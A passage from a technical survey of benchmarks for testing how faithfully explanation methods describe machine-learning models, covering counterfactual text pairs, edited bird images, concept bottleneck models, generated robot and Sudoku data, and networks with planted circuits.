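with the result limited to the range from 0 to 3. G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is a code for race, and ε is the random number. Suppose that R is 0 and ε is 0.7. A man gets 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for the psychiatric department. With the same random number, a woman gets 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care.

To create a pair, Toker and colleagues follow three steps:

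1. Keep the random numbers from the original text, along with a template for its structure and a short description of its speaker or author.
2. Change one concept, such as gender.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text from the new values with the same template and description.

GPT-4o always generates its most probable next word, because random sampling would introduce differences unrelated to the concept. The resulting effect includes indirect consequences, so if changing the nurse's gender also moves the nurse to intensive care, the effect of the new department counts as part of the effect of gender. CEBaB's editors, in contrast, had to keep the other aspects fixed.

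The nurse interview data set contains 1,317 pairs. The other two contain 932 pairs of medical forum posts, from which a model predicts a disease, and 998 pairs of personal statements, from which it rates job applicants. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, three fine-tuned on the generated texts and two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) used without fine-tuning. They averaged the three distances into one error. They also introduced order-faithfulness, which compares two concept changes in the same text. It is the share of output classes for which the explanation correctly identifies the change with the higher effect, so guessing would score about 0.5. Unlike the error, it doesn't penalise an explanation for using a different scale.

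| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a pre-trained model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
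| Concept erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods, which resemble CEBaB's baseline, find existing texts that have the new concept value but are otherwise similar, and compare the model's outputs. LEACE, which removes a concept from the model's activations, was suitable only for the disease data and the three fine-tuned models. ConceptSHAP, the eighth method, ranks concepts for a whole data set, so it is not in this table.

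The best method's lead depends partly on which model is being explained. The method finds similar texts with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and its error was only 0.16 when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o its error was 0.48, barely better than the 0.52 of matching by concept probabilities. The three concepts with the largest average effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants were work experience, education and race. The best method listed education, work experience and age, so an employer relying on it would have missed the influence of race.

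Language-model edits ranked effects no better than chance, although they had been the best method on CEBaB. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to change one concept while keeping fixed the concepts that influence it, and found this very effective. Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that crowdworkers and language models both make small changes to an existing text, so CEBaB may have measured how well a language model imitates human editors.

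That explanation is plausible, but LIBERTy may favour matching for a similar reason. The matching methods search among texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same causal model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the edits, was not given the equations and had to guess, for example, whether changing a nurse's gender would also change the nurse's department. Toker and colleagues also gave Gemini a slightly worse prompt than they could have. They report that it performed best when told which concepts could change as a result, but in their results the error was lower when it was told to keep all the other concepts fixed (0.54 against 0.57). The difference is too small to change the ranking.

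The better reference depends on the question. An applicant who asks whether the same statement would have been rated higher if a man had written it needs an edit that leaves education and work experience unchanged. LIBERTy's pairs measure a broader effect, because gender can influence education and experience in its causal model. Toker and colleagues point out that the causal model's equations don't have to be true of real applicants, because the benchmark compares an explanation with the explained model's measured response to the texts.

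Generated text does require the new assumption that the language model expresses the intended values and adds nothing else that matters. GPT-4o might describe a woman in warmer language than a man, and the benchmark would then count the effect of that warmth on the model being explained as an effect of gender. GPT-4o might also leave a value out. When 13 annotators checked a sample, they could find or infer 100% of the concept values in the medical posts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. If GPT-4o left the applicant's race out of both texts in a pair, the measured effect of race would be close to zero, however the model being explained would have responded to it.

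### Birds with one attribute replaced

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CBMs detect the concepts they name. Each of its 38,400 synthetic images shows one of 33 bird species from CUB with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. There are 50 images for each of the 768 combinations of species and attribute.

Prompting alone often failed. For example, the image generator produced an ordinary blue jay when the prompt described one with a yellow crown. Such generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same noise, one of the blue jay and the other of a bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar, which helped the yellow crown carry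 over to the blue jay. They then completed the pictures separately and discarded the second one.

Bader and colleagues made 500 images for each combination and kept the 50 that a vision-language model rated most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes that were clearly correct in fewer than 90% of these images, as well as combinations in which the rest of the bird had changed too much.

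The benchmark's S+ score is the share of images in which the model detects the inserted attribute, and its S− score is the share in which the model correctly predicts that the removed attribute is absent. The table shows S+ and 1 − S−, the share in which the model still detects the removed attribute.

| Model | Detects the inserted attribute | Still reports the removed attribute | Concept accuracy on CUB photographs |
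|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, trained independently | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| CBM, trained jointly | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| CBM with a separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0% | 79.4% |
| Six models in CBM-Bench | 28–34% | 39–50% | 72–96% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | – |

The two scores need to be read together, because a model that predicts "absent" for every attribute would never predict that the removed attribute is present. The CBM with separate networks nearly did this. People also had a different task, picking the attribute from a list instead of answering yes or no for each one. But they had little difficulty seeing the new attributes, so the edits were visible.

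The second-to-last row comes from Alshami and colleagues, who ran SUB on the six supervised models in CBM-Bench. All six reported the removed attribute more often than the one that replaced it. Their CEM scored 32.6% on the inserted attribute, compared with 45.7% in the original study, so the ranking of models seems to depend on how researchers train them. The failure itself appeared in both studies.

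Bader and colleagues attribute this failure to class memorisation, in which a model recognises the species and then outputs that species' usual attributes. For one blue jay with a yellow crown, a CBM predicted exactly the concept values of an ordinary blue jay. CUB encourages this by giving every bird of a species the same concept values.

However, shared labels can't be the whole cause. Bader and colleagues also trained CBMs on the original labels for individual photographs. Those models reported the removed attribute less often (26% instead of 48% with independent training), but also detected the inserted one less often (33% instead of 41%). Real blue jays nearly always have blue crowns, so a model can infer the crown from the species even when each photograph has its own labels.

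The artificial style of the images may also have contributed. Testing the same CBMs on synthetic birds with no attribute replaced would help check this. If they detected the blue crown on an unaltered synthetic blue jay but missed the yellow crown on an altered one, the style could not explain the failure. Unfamiliar images alone would also be unlikely to make a model keep predicting the original crown colour after it had been replaced, whereas memorisation would.

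### Concepts that occur together

Memorising species is one case of a more general problem: models using one concept to predict another. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) notes, earlier evidence for this came from attribution maps, so it depended on the maps being accurate. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) tested it more directly by removing the bill from a photograph of a bird. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence, and did so for two of the three even with the whole head removed.

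That was a single photograph, but they found a similar pattern in CUB's unedited test images. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on images with both concepts or neither to accuracy on images with only one. When two concepts were strongly correlated, such as a yellow belly and a yellow breast, accuracy was lower on the images with only one of them.

This comparison works on ordinary labelled data, but it can give a different result from editing the image. On German traffic signs, the concepts "number 1" and "number 2" often appear together. The model's accuracy for "number 2" fell on signs with only one of the two digits, which suggested that it had trouble with that concept. But when Heidemann and colleagues erased the 1 from a sign, neither prediction changed much, whereas erasing the 2 changed both. The model was apparently using the 2 to predict the 1. The researchers suspect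 that other correlated features distorted the comparison based on labels.

They also trained models on generated pictures of 3D shapes, where they could set the correlation. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together in training, the model's accuracy on uncorrelated test pictures was 99.5% for the torus but 43.1% for the icosphere. It had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other. In a milder case, with a correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, an ordinary test set with the same correlation didn't reveal the problem, but removing the icosphere from the pictures did.

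At a correlation of 0.94, giving extra weight in training to pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. This method requires some pictures that show one concept without the other, and CUB has few or none for many pairs of concepts. Heidemann and colleagues also tried a separate network for each concept, which mainly protected the other shapes from side effects. The same design detected almost none of SUB's inserted attributes.

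### Edits that change too much

An edit isolates the effect of a concept only if it changes nothing else that affects the model's output. In the waiter review, the editor replaced "ignored us" with "looked after us" and also changed "but" to "and". A sentiment model could respond to the word "but", and the measured effect of service would then include that response. CEBaB's labels don't record such changes because they cover only the four aspects. Abraham and colleagues also found that crowdworkers often had to rewrite much of a review to make the requested change. An evaluator could estimate the size of the problem by having people reword reviews without changing any aspect and measuring how much the model's output changes.

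As in the deletion tests, removing part of an image produces an unfamiliar input. A model might stop predicting "black bill" on a headless bird because the picture is strange, even if it never used the bill. A changed prediction is therefore ambiguous, and much less informative than an unchanged one. If the model still predicts a black bill after the head is removed, it can't be basing that prediction on the bill.

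## Tests on generated data with a known labelling rule

An evaluator who generates a data set can decide which cues predict the label and how reliably. This is rarely possible with real photographs, because stripes come with zebras and blue crowns with blue jays. Generated data are also easier to edit cleanly, since a program can redraw a picture with only one property changed.

### Captions of varying reliability

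Kim and colleagues included an early test of this kind in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. A noise level p set the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct one. At p = 0 every cab carried the word "cab", so a network could classify it by the caption, the object or both. At p = 1 the captions were useless. The researchers trained four networks, each on images with a different noise level.

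The captions' reliability doesn't show which cue a network learned to use, so each network was tested on photographs without captions. The networks recognised cabs well at every noise level, even when the caption had always been right, so they didn't need captions to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, which suggests that the networks had relied on captions when these were reliable.

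They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts, the object and the caption. To isolate the caption, they trained its CAV on pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled. The scores followed the accuracies. The object's score was high for cabs at every noise level and rose with the noise level for cucumbers. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from comparing trends across only four networks.

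Attribution maps did badly on the same networks. Kim and colleagues showed two kinds of map to 50 people, who rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. But the comparison with TCAV is uneven, because nobody asked people to interpret the TCAV scores.

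Accuracy on images without captions is also an incomplete reference. High accuracy shows that a network can recognise the object without a caption, but the network may still respond to a caption when there is one. An evaluator could measure the caption's effect by writing "zebra" on a photograph of a cab and recording how far the score for "cab" falls.

### Pasted objects, removable parts and coloured shapes

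In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) controlled which cue mattered by giving the same pictures different labels. They pasted objects from ten categories, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten categories, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, and raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%, which confirmed that the two networks relied on different cues.

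An explanation method should therefore give the object more importance in the object network than in the scene network. TCAV showed the largest difference, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which tends to trace edges, showed the dog's outline no matter how little the dog mattered.

Yang and Kim also varied how informative a pasted dog was. When dogs appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them lowered it only from 95% to 93%. The scores from TCAV and Grad-CAM closely tracked this decline in the dog's importance, and the other methods' scores changed much less.

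To test for false alarms, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture barely changed the network's output. Most methods still gave the dog much more importance than the scenery it covered, in over 80% of the pictures. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did better. Plain gradients had shown little contrast between the object and scene networks, so a method's rank depended on the test. The benchmark measures only relative importance. A method that scored the dog at 0.9 in the object network and 0.5 in the scene network would show a clear contrast, even though the scene network doesn't need the dog.

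In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth measured how much a network relies on each part of a bird. They drew 50 imaginary species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To test the beak, they redrew a bird without it and recorded how far the network's score for that species fell. The main problem with deleting pixels from photographs is that the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. *FunnyBirds* avoids this by including birds with missing parts in the training images.

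They tested 24 combinations of explanation method and model, and compared each explanation's ranking of the parts with the measured falls. None of the methods could reliably rank the parts, though they tended to find the important ones. BagNet had the best overall score. This network classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so its computation is close to what an attribution map can express.

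ProtoPNet, which justifies a prediction by matching patches of the image to patches from training images, did poorly. Only 510 of 1,000 matches paired patches of the same body part, and 26.3% of the test-image patches touched no bird part.

Removing one part at a time assumes that the network handles each part separately, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. Two redundant parts could therefore both seem unimportant.

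*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces a data set called Elements for studying CAVs. Each picture contains four shapes that vary in colour, form and texture, and each combination of two or three properties, such as "striped triangles", has its own class. To be accurate on all the classes, a network must distinguish striped triangles from striped squares and from solid triangles.

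In one version of the data, only triangles could be red, although triangles could also be blue or green. The TCAV score of red for the class "striped triangles" was high in this version, but not when every combination was equally common. The network still recognised the class in all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red. They attribute the high score to the CAV for red becoming more similar to the CAV for triangles.

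That explanation is plausible, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network didn't need red. Red could still raise the class score slightly, and the TCAV score counts a slight effect as much as a large one. Redrawing the blue triangle in red and recording the change in the class score would show whether red has this effect.

The choice of layer can also reverse a TCAV result. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although both layers represented shapes well.

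### When the network has not learned the data rule

Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on pictures in which every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The labelling rule still defines "striped triangles" by stripes and shape, but a network that detects red stripes instead will also label every picture correctly.

Suppose a network has learned to use colour, so the faithful explanation is "striped and red". An evaluator who compares explanations with the data rule would reject it and accept "striped and triangular", which is false of this network. As with the bathtubs and white tiles, more pictures of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. TCAV couldn't separate the two concepts either, because their CAVs were almost as similar to each other as two CAVs for the same concept.

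Editing the pictures can separate them. The table shows the scores that three imaginary networks give four striped shapes for the class "striped triangles".

| Picture | Network that uses shape | Network that uses colour | Network that accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue triangle | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Red square | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue square | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

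As with CEBaB's edited reviews, the correct answer is the network's measured response. If changing the colour lowers the score by 0.90 and changing the shape has no effect, an explanation that names red is right, regardless of the rule used to label the data. Single edits aren't always enough. For the network that accepts either property, changing only the colour or only the shape leaves the score at 0.95, so the evaluator has to change both to discover that the network uses them.

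The drawback of this solution is that the network has never seen a blue triangle. Hesse and colleagues could put birds with missing parts into the training data, but adding blue triangles would remove the correlation that the evaluator wants to study. Two networks trained on the same pictures might respond differently to a blue triangle, so the evaluator has to measure each network separately. An alternative is to build a network with a chosen mechanism, so that the evaluator doesn't have to infer what it learned.

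Nicolson and colleagues state that knowing how concepts relate to classes in the data isn't enough to test faithfulness, so they give every combination of properties its own class. A network then can't be accurate without using the properties correctly. This guarantee fails if red and triangle always occur together, because classes such as "blue triangles" no longer exist.

The benchmark of imaginary birds uses both kinds of reference. One of its measures compares the parts an explanation names with sets of parts that are enough to identify the species under the data rule. Hesse and colleagues leave out misclassified birds, which helps, but a network can still classify a bird correctly using parts other than those the explanation names. Their measure based on removing parts doesn't have this weakness.

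### The robot generator

*Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 NeurIPS paper by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, uses generated data to test when concept corrections improve a CBM's predictions. It compares the predicted labels with the true ones before and after correction, so it doesn't need to assume that the CBM has learned the labelling rule.

Its main task is to sort imaginary robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts each have two basic forms, such as a round or a square head. Feet also come in ten finer types (five pointy and five flat) and hands in six, which gives 7,680 different robots. In the main experiment, the probability that a robot is a Glorp depends on a score s:

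$$\Pr(\text{Glorp}) = \sigma(4.2\,s)$$

$$s = 6\,(\text{mouth} + \text{body} + \text{head} + \text{antennae} + \text{ears}) + 8\,\text{feet} - 3\,\text{knees} - 2\,\text{elbows} - 16.5$$

Each word stands for 1 if the robot has the matching property (a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae, triangular ears, pointy feet, knees and elbows) and 0 if it doesn't. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A robot with only a closed mouth, a round body and a round head has a score of 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is a Glorp with a probability of 99.8%. This case is close enough that adding knees, which have a small weight, lowers the score to −1.5 and the probability to 0.2%.

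The generator lets a researcher change one condition at a time:

- the rule, including which body parts matter and how much randomness the labels contain
- how often each kind of robot appears, and whether the training data omit some foot types
- the list of concepts, which can treat feet as one concept or as several finer ones
- the share of concept labels that are wrong or missing
- the format, which can be a picture at a chosen resolution, a written description or a table of true values

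A researcher using bird photographs could not make most of these changes. If a CBM fails on CUB, the cause might be the architecture, the annotators or an incomplete list of attributes, and it is harder to tell which because nobody knows the true labelling rule.

### How the list of concepts limits correction

The main experiment used 32 × 32 pixel pictures and trained every model ten times. The training robots had only six of the ten foot types, while the test robots had all ten. An ordinary network predicting the robot's type directly from the picture reached 88% accuracy. The table shows the CBM's accuracy with three lists of concepts. A program corrected the concepts to their true values, but only for robots where a correction seemed reasonably likely to change the prediction.

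| List of concepts | Before correction | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's own concepts (7) | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concepts found from a sample (12) | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same 12 concepts, labelled by a machine | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |

With the rule's own concepts, correction raised the CBM from below the ordinary network to 4 points above it. Nearly all of the gain came from the first correction. At this resolution the CBM detected knees no better than chance, so knees needed correcting most often.

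Even perfect correction left an error of 8%, because the researchers omitted elbows from the list of properties, as real annotators might. Under the rule, someone who knew only the other seven properties would be right about 93% of the time, so the CBM's 92.0% accuracy is close to the best possible with this list.

The list "found from a sample" imitates annotators who examine the training robots and write down what they see. They would list six foot types, such as "pointy square" and "flat five-sided", instead of the pointy/flat distinction that the rule uses. In the test data, 40% of the robots have one of the four other foot types. All six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent" for these robots, so the list doesn't show whether they have pointy feet, the feature with the largest weight in the rule.

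The errors occur where this explanation predicts. A person who corrects concepts can't supply one that the model lacks, and even with every concept corrected, the CBM was right on 77% of the robots with unseen foot types, compared with 92% of the others. With the rule's own concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%.

The researchers tested three other architectures that pass information from the image around or alongside the concept values, and so might have recovered the missing distinction. None of them outperformed the ordinary network with this list, even with perfect corrections, and each had a different problem:

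- **CEM**, the concept embedding model, did encode the information. A simple classifier could read pointy or flat feet from its embeddings with 99% accuracy when trained on robots with unseen foot types. When trained on the familiar types, its accuracy on the unseen ones ranged from 30% to 90%. CEM's own label predictor had also seen only familiar types, and it made little use of the information.
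- **ProbCBM**, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For knees, which it could not detect, the two vectors were nearly identical. A correction therefore erased what the image had contributed and added almost nothing.
- **ECBM** uses a single encoding of the image for the concepts and the label. When the researchers stopped training it on the concepts, its accuracy before correction rose by 8 points, so learning an incomplete list had made the encoding worse.

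### Who makes the corrections, and with what constraints

Corrections that are accurate on average can still be of little use. The researchers compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that was given a larger picture of the robot and was right about 80% of the time overall. With one correction per robot and the rule's own concepts, the expert raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it to 83.9%.

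The difference came from knees, the concept that most often needed correcting and one the language model got right only half the time. When the researchers replaced the model's answers for knees with the expert's, accuracy rose to 88.5%. The reverse swap, using the expert's answers with the model's for knees, gave only 84.0%. Swapping answers is easy when every true value is available in the program, and it identifies the cause much more convincingly than comparing average accuracies.

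A similar problem arises when people add their own knowledge to a model. Suppose someone believes knees can't count against a robot being a Glorp, and prevents the CBM from giving them a negative weight. Training then sets the weight to zero. Accuracy before correction improves, because the CBM no longer uses its guesses about knees. But correcting every concept now adds only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. A developer who tested the two models without corrections would therefore choose the constrained one, even though it is less accurate after correction.

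Overall accuracy can also hide a failure when one type is rare. In another experiment, a simpler rule labelled 87.5% of the robots as Glorps. ProbCBM reached 87.5% accuracy by predicting "Glorp" every time, and correcting up to three of the concepts in the rule barely changed that. Correcting all of them raised its accuracy to 91.6% and the standard CBM's from 83.9% to 97.3%.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

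Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many developers let another model do it. In the machine-labelled version of the experiment, CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, labelled the twelve concepts found from the sample. Perfect correction lowered the accuracy of the CBM trained on these labels from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing between two equally common types.

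CLIP's labels might be to blame. If CLIP's score for "pointy square feet" tracks something else, the label predictor has learned to use that other thing, and the true value will mislead it. To separate this problem from leakage, Skirzyński and colleagues reran the corrections with the model's own answers, rounded to "present" or "absent". For example, if a detector considers a concept slightly more likely present than absent, the test enters "present" as if a person had confirmed it. Rounding removes only the information about how strongly the detector responded, and no concept changes from present to absent or back.

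Using the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and using the true values lowered it by 14.7, averaged over correcting up to one, up to three and all concepts. Most of the drop therefore occurred without any change in the answers. The researchers conclude that the label predictor had relied on leakage.

Lost information may not be the only reason for low accuracy in this test. This type of CBM works with similarity scores, and correcting a concept to "present" sets its score to the 95th percentile of its training values, while correcting it to "absent" sets it to the 5th. Many extreme scores at once might make the label predictor less accurate, even if the exact scores had carried no extra information. Retraining the label predictor on the rounded answers would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy stayed low, the lost information would have to be the cause.

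CEM also leaked information when it used the rule's own concepts. It lost 16.4 points on the corrected robots when it received its own answers, but gained 18.0 points from the true values. The loss of leaked information was about as large as with machine labels or larger, but good concepts supplied enough new information to outweigh it. The standard CBM with the rule's concepts lost nothing when it received its own answers.

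Perfect correction also lowered the CBM's accuracy with two concept lists that machines had both chosen and labelled. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1% with concepts written by a language model, and from 74.2% to 68.4% with single words selected by CLIP.

The researchers repeated the comparison on real images of skin lesions and birds. The table shows accuracy before correction and with all concepts corrected.

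| Images | Concepts labelled by people | Concepts labelled by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | 69.0% → 83.8% | 69.7% → 68.8% |
| 25 bird species from CUB | 39.6% → 70.6% | 84.8% → 44.5% |

Correction again helped only when people had labelled the concepts. On the skin lesions, the CBM with CLIP's labels lost more accuracy after partial correction, dropping to 60.0% when up to two concepts were corrected. The bird results come from a single training run, but the difference is very large. The CBM with CLIP's labels was also far more accurate before correction, as one would expect from leakage.

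### The Sudoku generator

The robot benchmark represents tasks in which an expert uses a model's advice. The second benchmark represents routine checking, in which a model handles the clear cases and leaves the rest to a person. Its task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. A board is valid if every row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and these 27 conditions are the concepts.

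The generator finds a valid board with an optimisation program and derives others from it, for instance by exchanging all the 1s and 2s. It makes invalid boards by swapping or duplicating entries, then checks the 27 conditions again. Finally, it draws each board with printed starting digits, handwritten answers and the pencil marks that players make in the corners of cells. A researcher can vary the resolution, handwriting, pencil marks, line widths and board size, flip some training labels, or add symbols that don't belong in a Sudoku.

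The number of conditions makes small errors costly. If a detector errs on each of m concepts independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one error on a board is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^m$$

With 50 pixels per cell, the CBM judged 97.5% of the conditions correctly. At that accuracy, the formula predicts an error on about half of the boards, but 25.4% actually had one. Errors are not independent, since one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block together. With 10 pixels per cell, accuracy on the conditions fell to 92.3%, and the share of boards with an error rose to 58.7%.

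The researchers let each model abstain when it was unsure and set the threshold for 99% accuracy on the boards it did label. A person could then check some conditions on the remaining boards. They measured the benefit as

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards labelled} - \text{average share of conditions checked}$$

With up to three checks per deferred board at the higher resolution, the CBM labelled 84.0% of the boards. The checks amounted to 2.1% of all conditions, so the CBM saved 81.9% of the work. The table shows the work saved by each model.

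| Model | 50 pixels: no checks | Up to 3 | All 27 | 10 pixels: no checks | Up to 3 | All 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

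Many of these averages vary widely between training runs, with standard errors of up to 15 points, so small differences between the concept-based models mean little. The gap to the ordinary network is much larger, but the comparison was uneven. The concept-based models had 27 extra labels for each of the 600 training boards, and their design already grouped the cells into rows, columns and blocks. The ordinary network had to learn the conditions from the final labels. The result shows how useful the concepts were in this task, but an ordinary network with more data or a better-suited design might do much better. The results also depend on the accuracy target, since at 90% instead of 99%, the CBM saved 99.4% of the work at the higher resolution without any checks.

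Checking more conditions sometimes saved less work because the CBM's label predictor had learned only an approximation of the rule that all 27 conditions must hold. A person who has checked all 27 knows whether the board is valid, but the predictor converts a weighted sum of the concepts into a probability. It gave boards with exactly two failed conditions an average 89% probability of being valid. It therefore abstained on 42% of the deferred boards even after a person had checked every condition, and all of that checking counted against the work saved.

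The CBM had the right concepts and their true values but still did not compute the data rule. An explanation that the model requires all 27 conditions would match the rule but misdescribe the model. Here, the developer can write the rule into the model. In a separate test on the boards' digits with 30% of the training labels flipped, a CBM with the rule built in lost no accuracy, one that learned its label predictor lost about 5 points, and the ordinary network lost about 20.

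### Settings and limits

Results from these generators depend on the settings. The researchers released the generators as a software package, and its page, PyPI's *Concept Benchmark*, shows a CBM improving from 86.7% to 97.7% after correction. These figures aren't comparable with the 84.5% and 92.0% above because the example uses a default rule based on only three body parts. According to the page's text, this rule requires a Glorp to have knees, but the listed settings give knees a weight of −5, which makes a robot with knees less likely to be a Glorp. Anyone who scores explanations against the rule should therefore take it from the code.

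Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks to diagnose models, not to rank them. They state that the tasks are simpler than real ones, so the accuracies and savings may be too optimistic. They also say they tested only some of the mechanisms that affect CBMs. They expect a finding to carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it, such as an office checking that every mandatory section of a form is complete, but confirming this needs separate evidence. The main risk they see is that someone will treat a good result on robots or Sudoku boards as proof that a model is safe to deploy.

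## Tests on networks with a planted mechanism

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to a processor that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, in which they could record or disable any transistor while the chip started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

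Disabling one transistor at a time resembles the deletion tests for attribution maps. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. For the rest, nearly 400, it stopped only one or two games. Transistors carry out simple general functions, such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher might conclude from these results that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

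The other analyses were also misleading or shallow. Five transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none had a direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence each other correctly found that the registers (small memory stores) affect the accumulator (which holds the results of calculations), but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few signals recovered the chip's clock, but this explains little about how the chip processes information.

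Jonas and Kording argue that neuroscientists should first try their methods on complex systems that people already understand. They compared their own results informally with the textbook account of the chip and did not compute a score. They suggest that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game.

Researchers can run the same kind of check on neural networks by planting a mechanism in them. Controlling the training data alone isn't enough, because a network trained on red triangles may learn to detect red instead of triangles. The benchmarks below differ in the mechanism planted and in the test for whether a method has found it.

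### Functions to describe

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small generated functions for language models to investigate. The model sends inputs to a function, receives the outputs and then describes what the function does. One function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, for which it returns "undefined". Others do arithmetic, rearrange the letters of a word, or rate how closely a word relates to a topic such as winter sports.

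For numeric functions, the investigator writes code. If f is the true function and g is the investigator's version, the answer counts as correct when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^2\right]} < 0.1$$

When a description is in words, a second language model reads it along with three input-output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the pair that best matches the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

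GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions. On functions that change words, it succeeded on 23% when its code had to reproduce ten outputs exactly, but on 82% when the second model judged its descriptions. The second test is lenient because only two of the ten test cases for a function with an exception come from that exception. A description that omits South America could still pass the other eight.

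Overall, the researchers found that GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Much stronger models now exist, so that figure is out of date, but the gap between 23% and 82% would concern anyone who scores descriptions this way. The choice of inputs also matters. When GPT-4 started with ten example words, two of them related to the topic, its success on the topic functions rose from 56% to 89%.

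FIND tests whether an investigator can describe a function's behaviour. The investigator sees only inputs and outputs, so the benchmark can't distinguish two functions that produce the same outputs in different ways.

### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) planted circuits inside transformers, the type of network that language models use. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. An existing tool called Tracr can translate a short program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, which is very unlike a trained network. Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow the same programs.

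The training relies on interchange interventions, which replace an intermediate value with the one that a different input would have produced. Suppose a program computes 3x + 2 by first computing 3x. For x = 1 the intermediate value is 3 and the output is 5. If we replace the 3 with 12, the value for x = 4, the output becomes 14. The researchers assigned each step of the program to a part of the network and trained the network to meet three conditions:

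1. On ordinary inputs, it gives the correct output.
2. After an interchange in a part assigned to a step, it gives the same output as the program after the same interchange.
3. After an interchange in any other part, its output stays the same.

They added the third condition to an earlier training method. In networks trained without this condition, parts outside the planted circuit also affected the output, so the circuit was not the whole mechanism.

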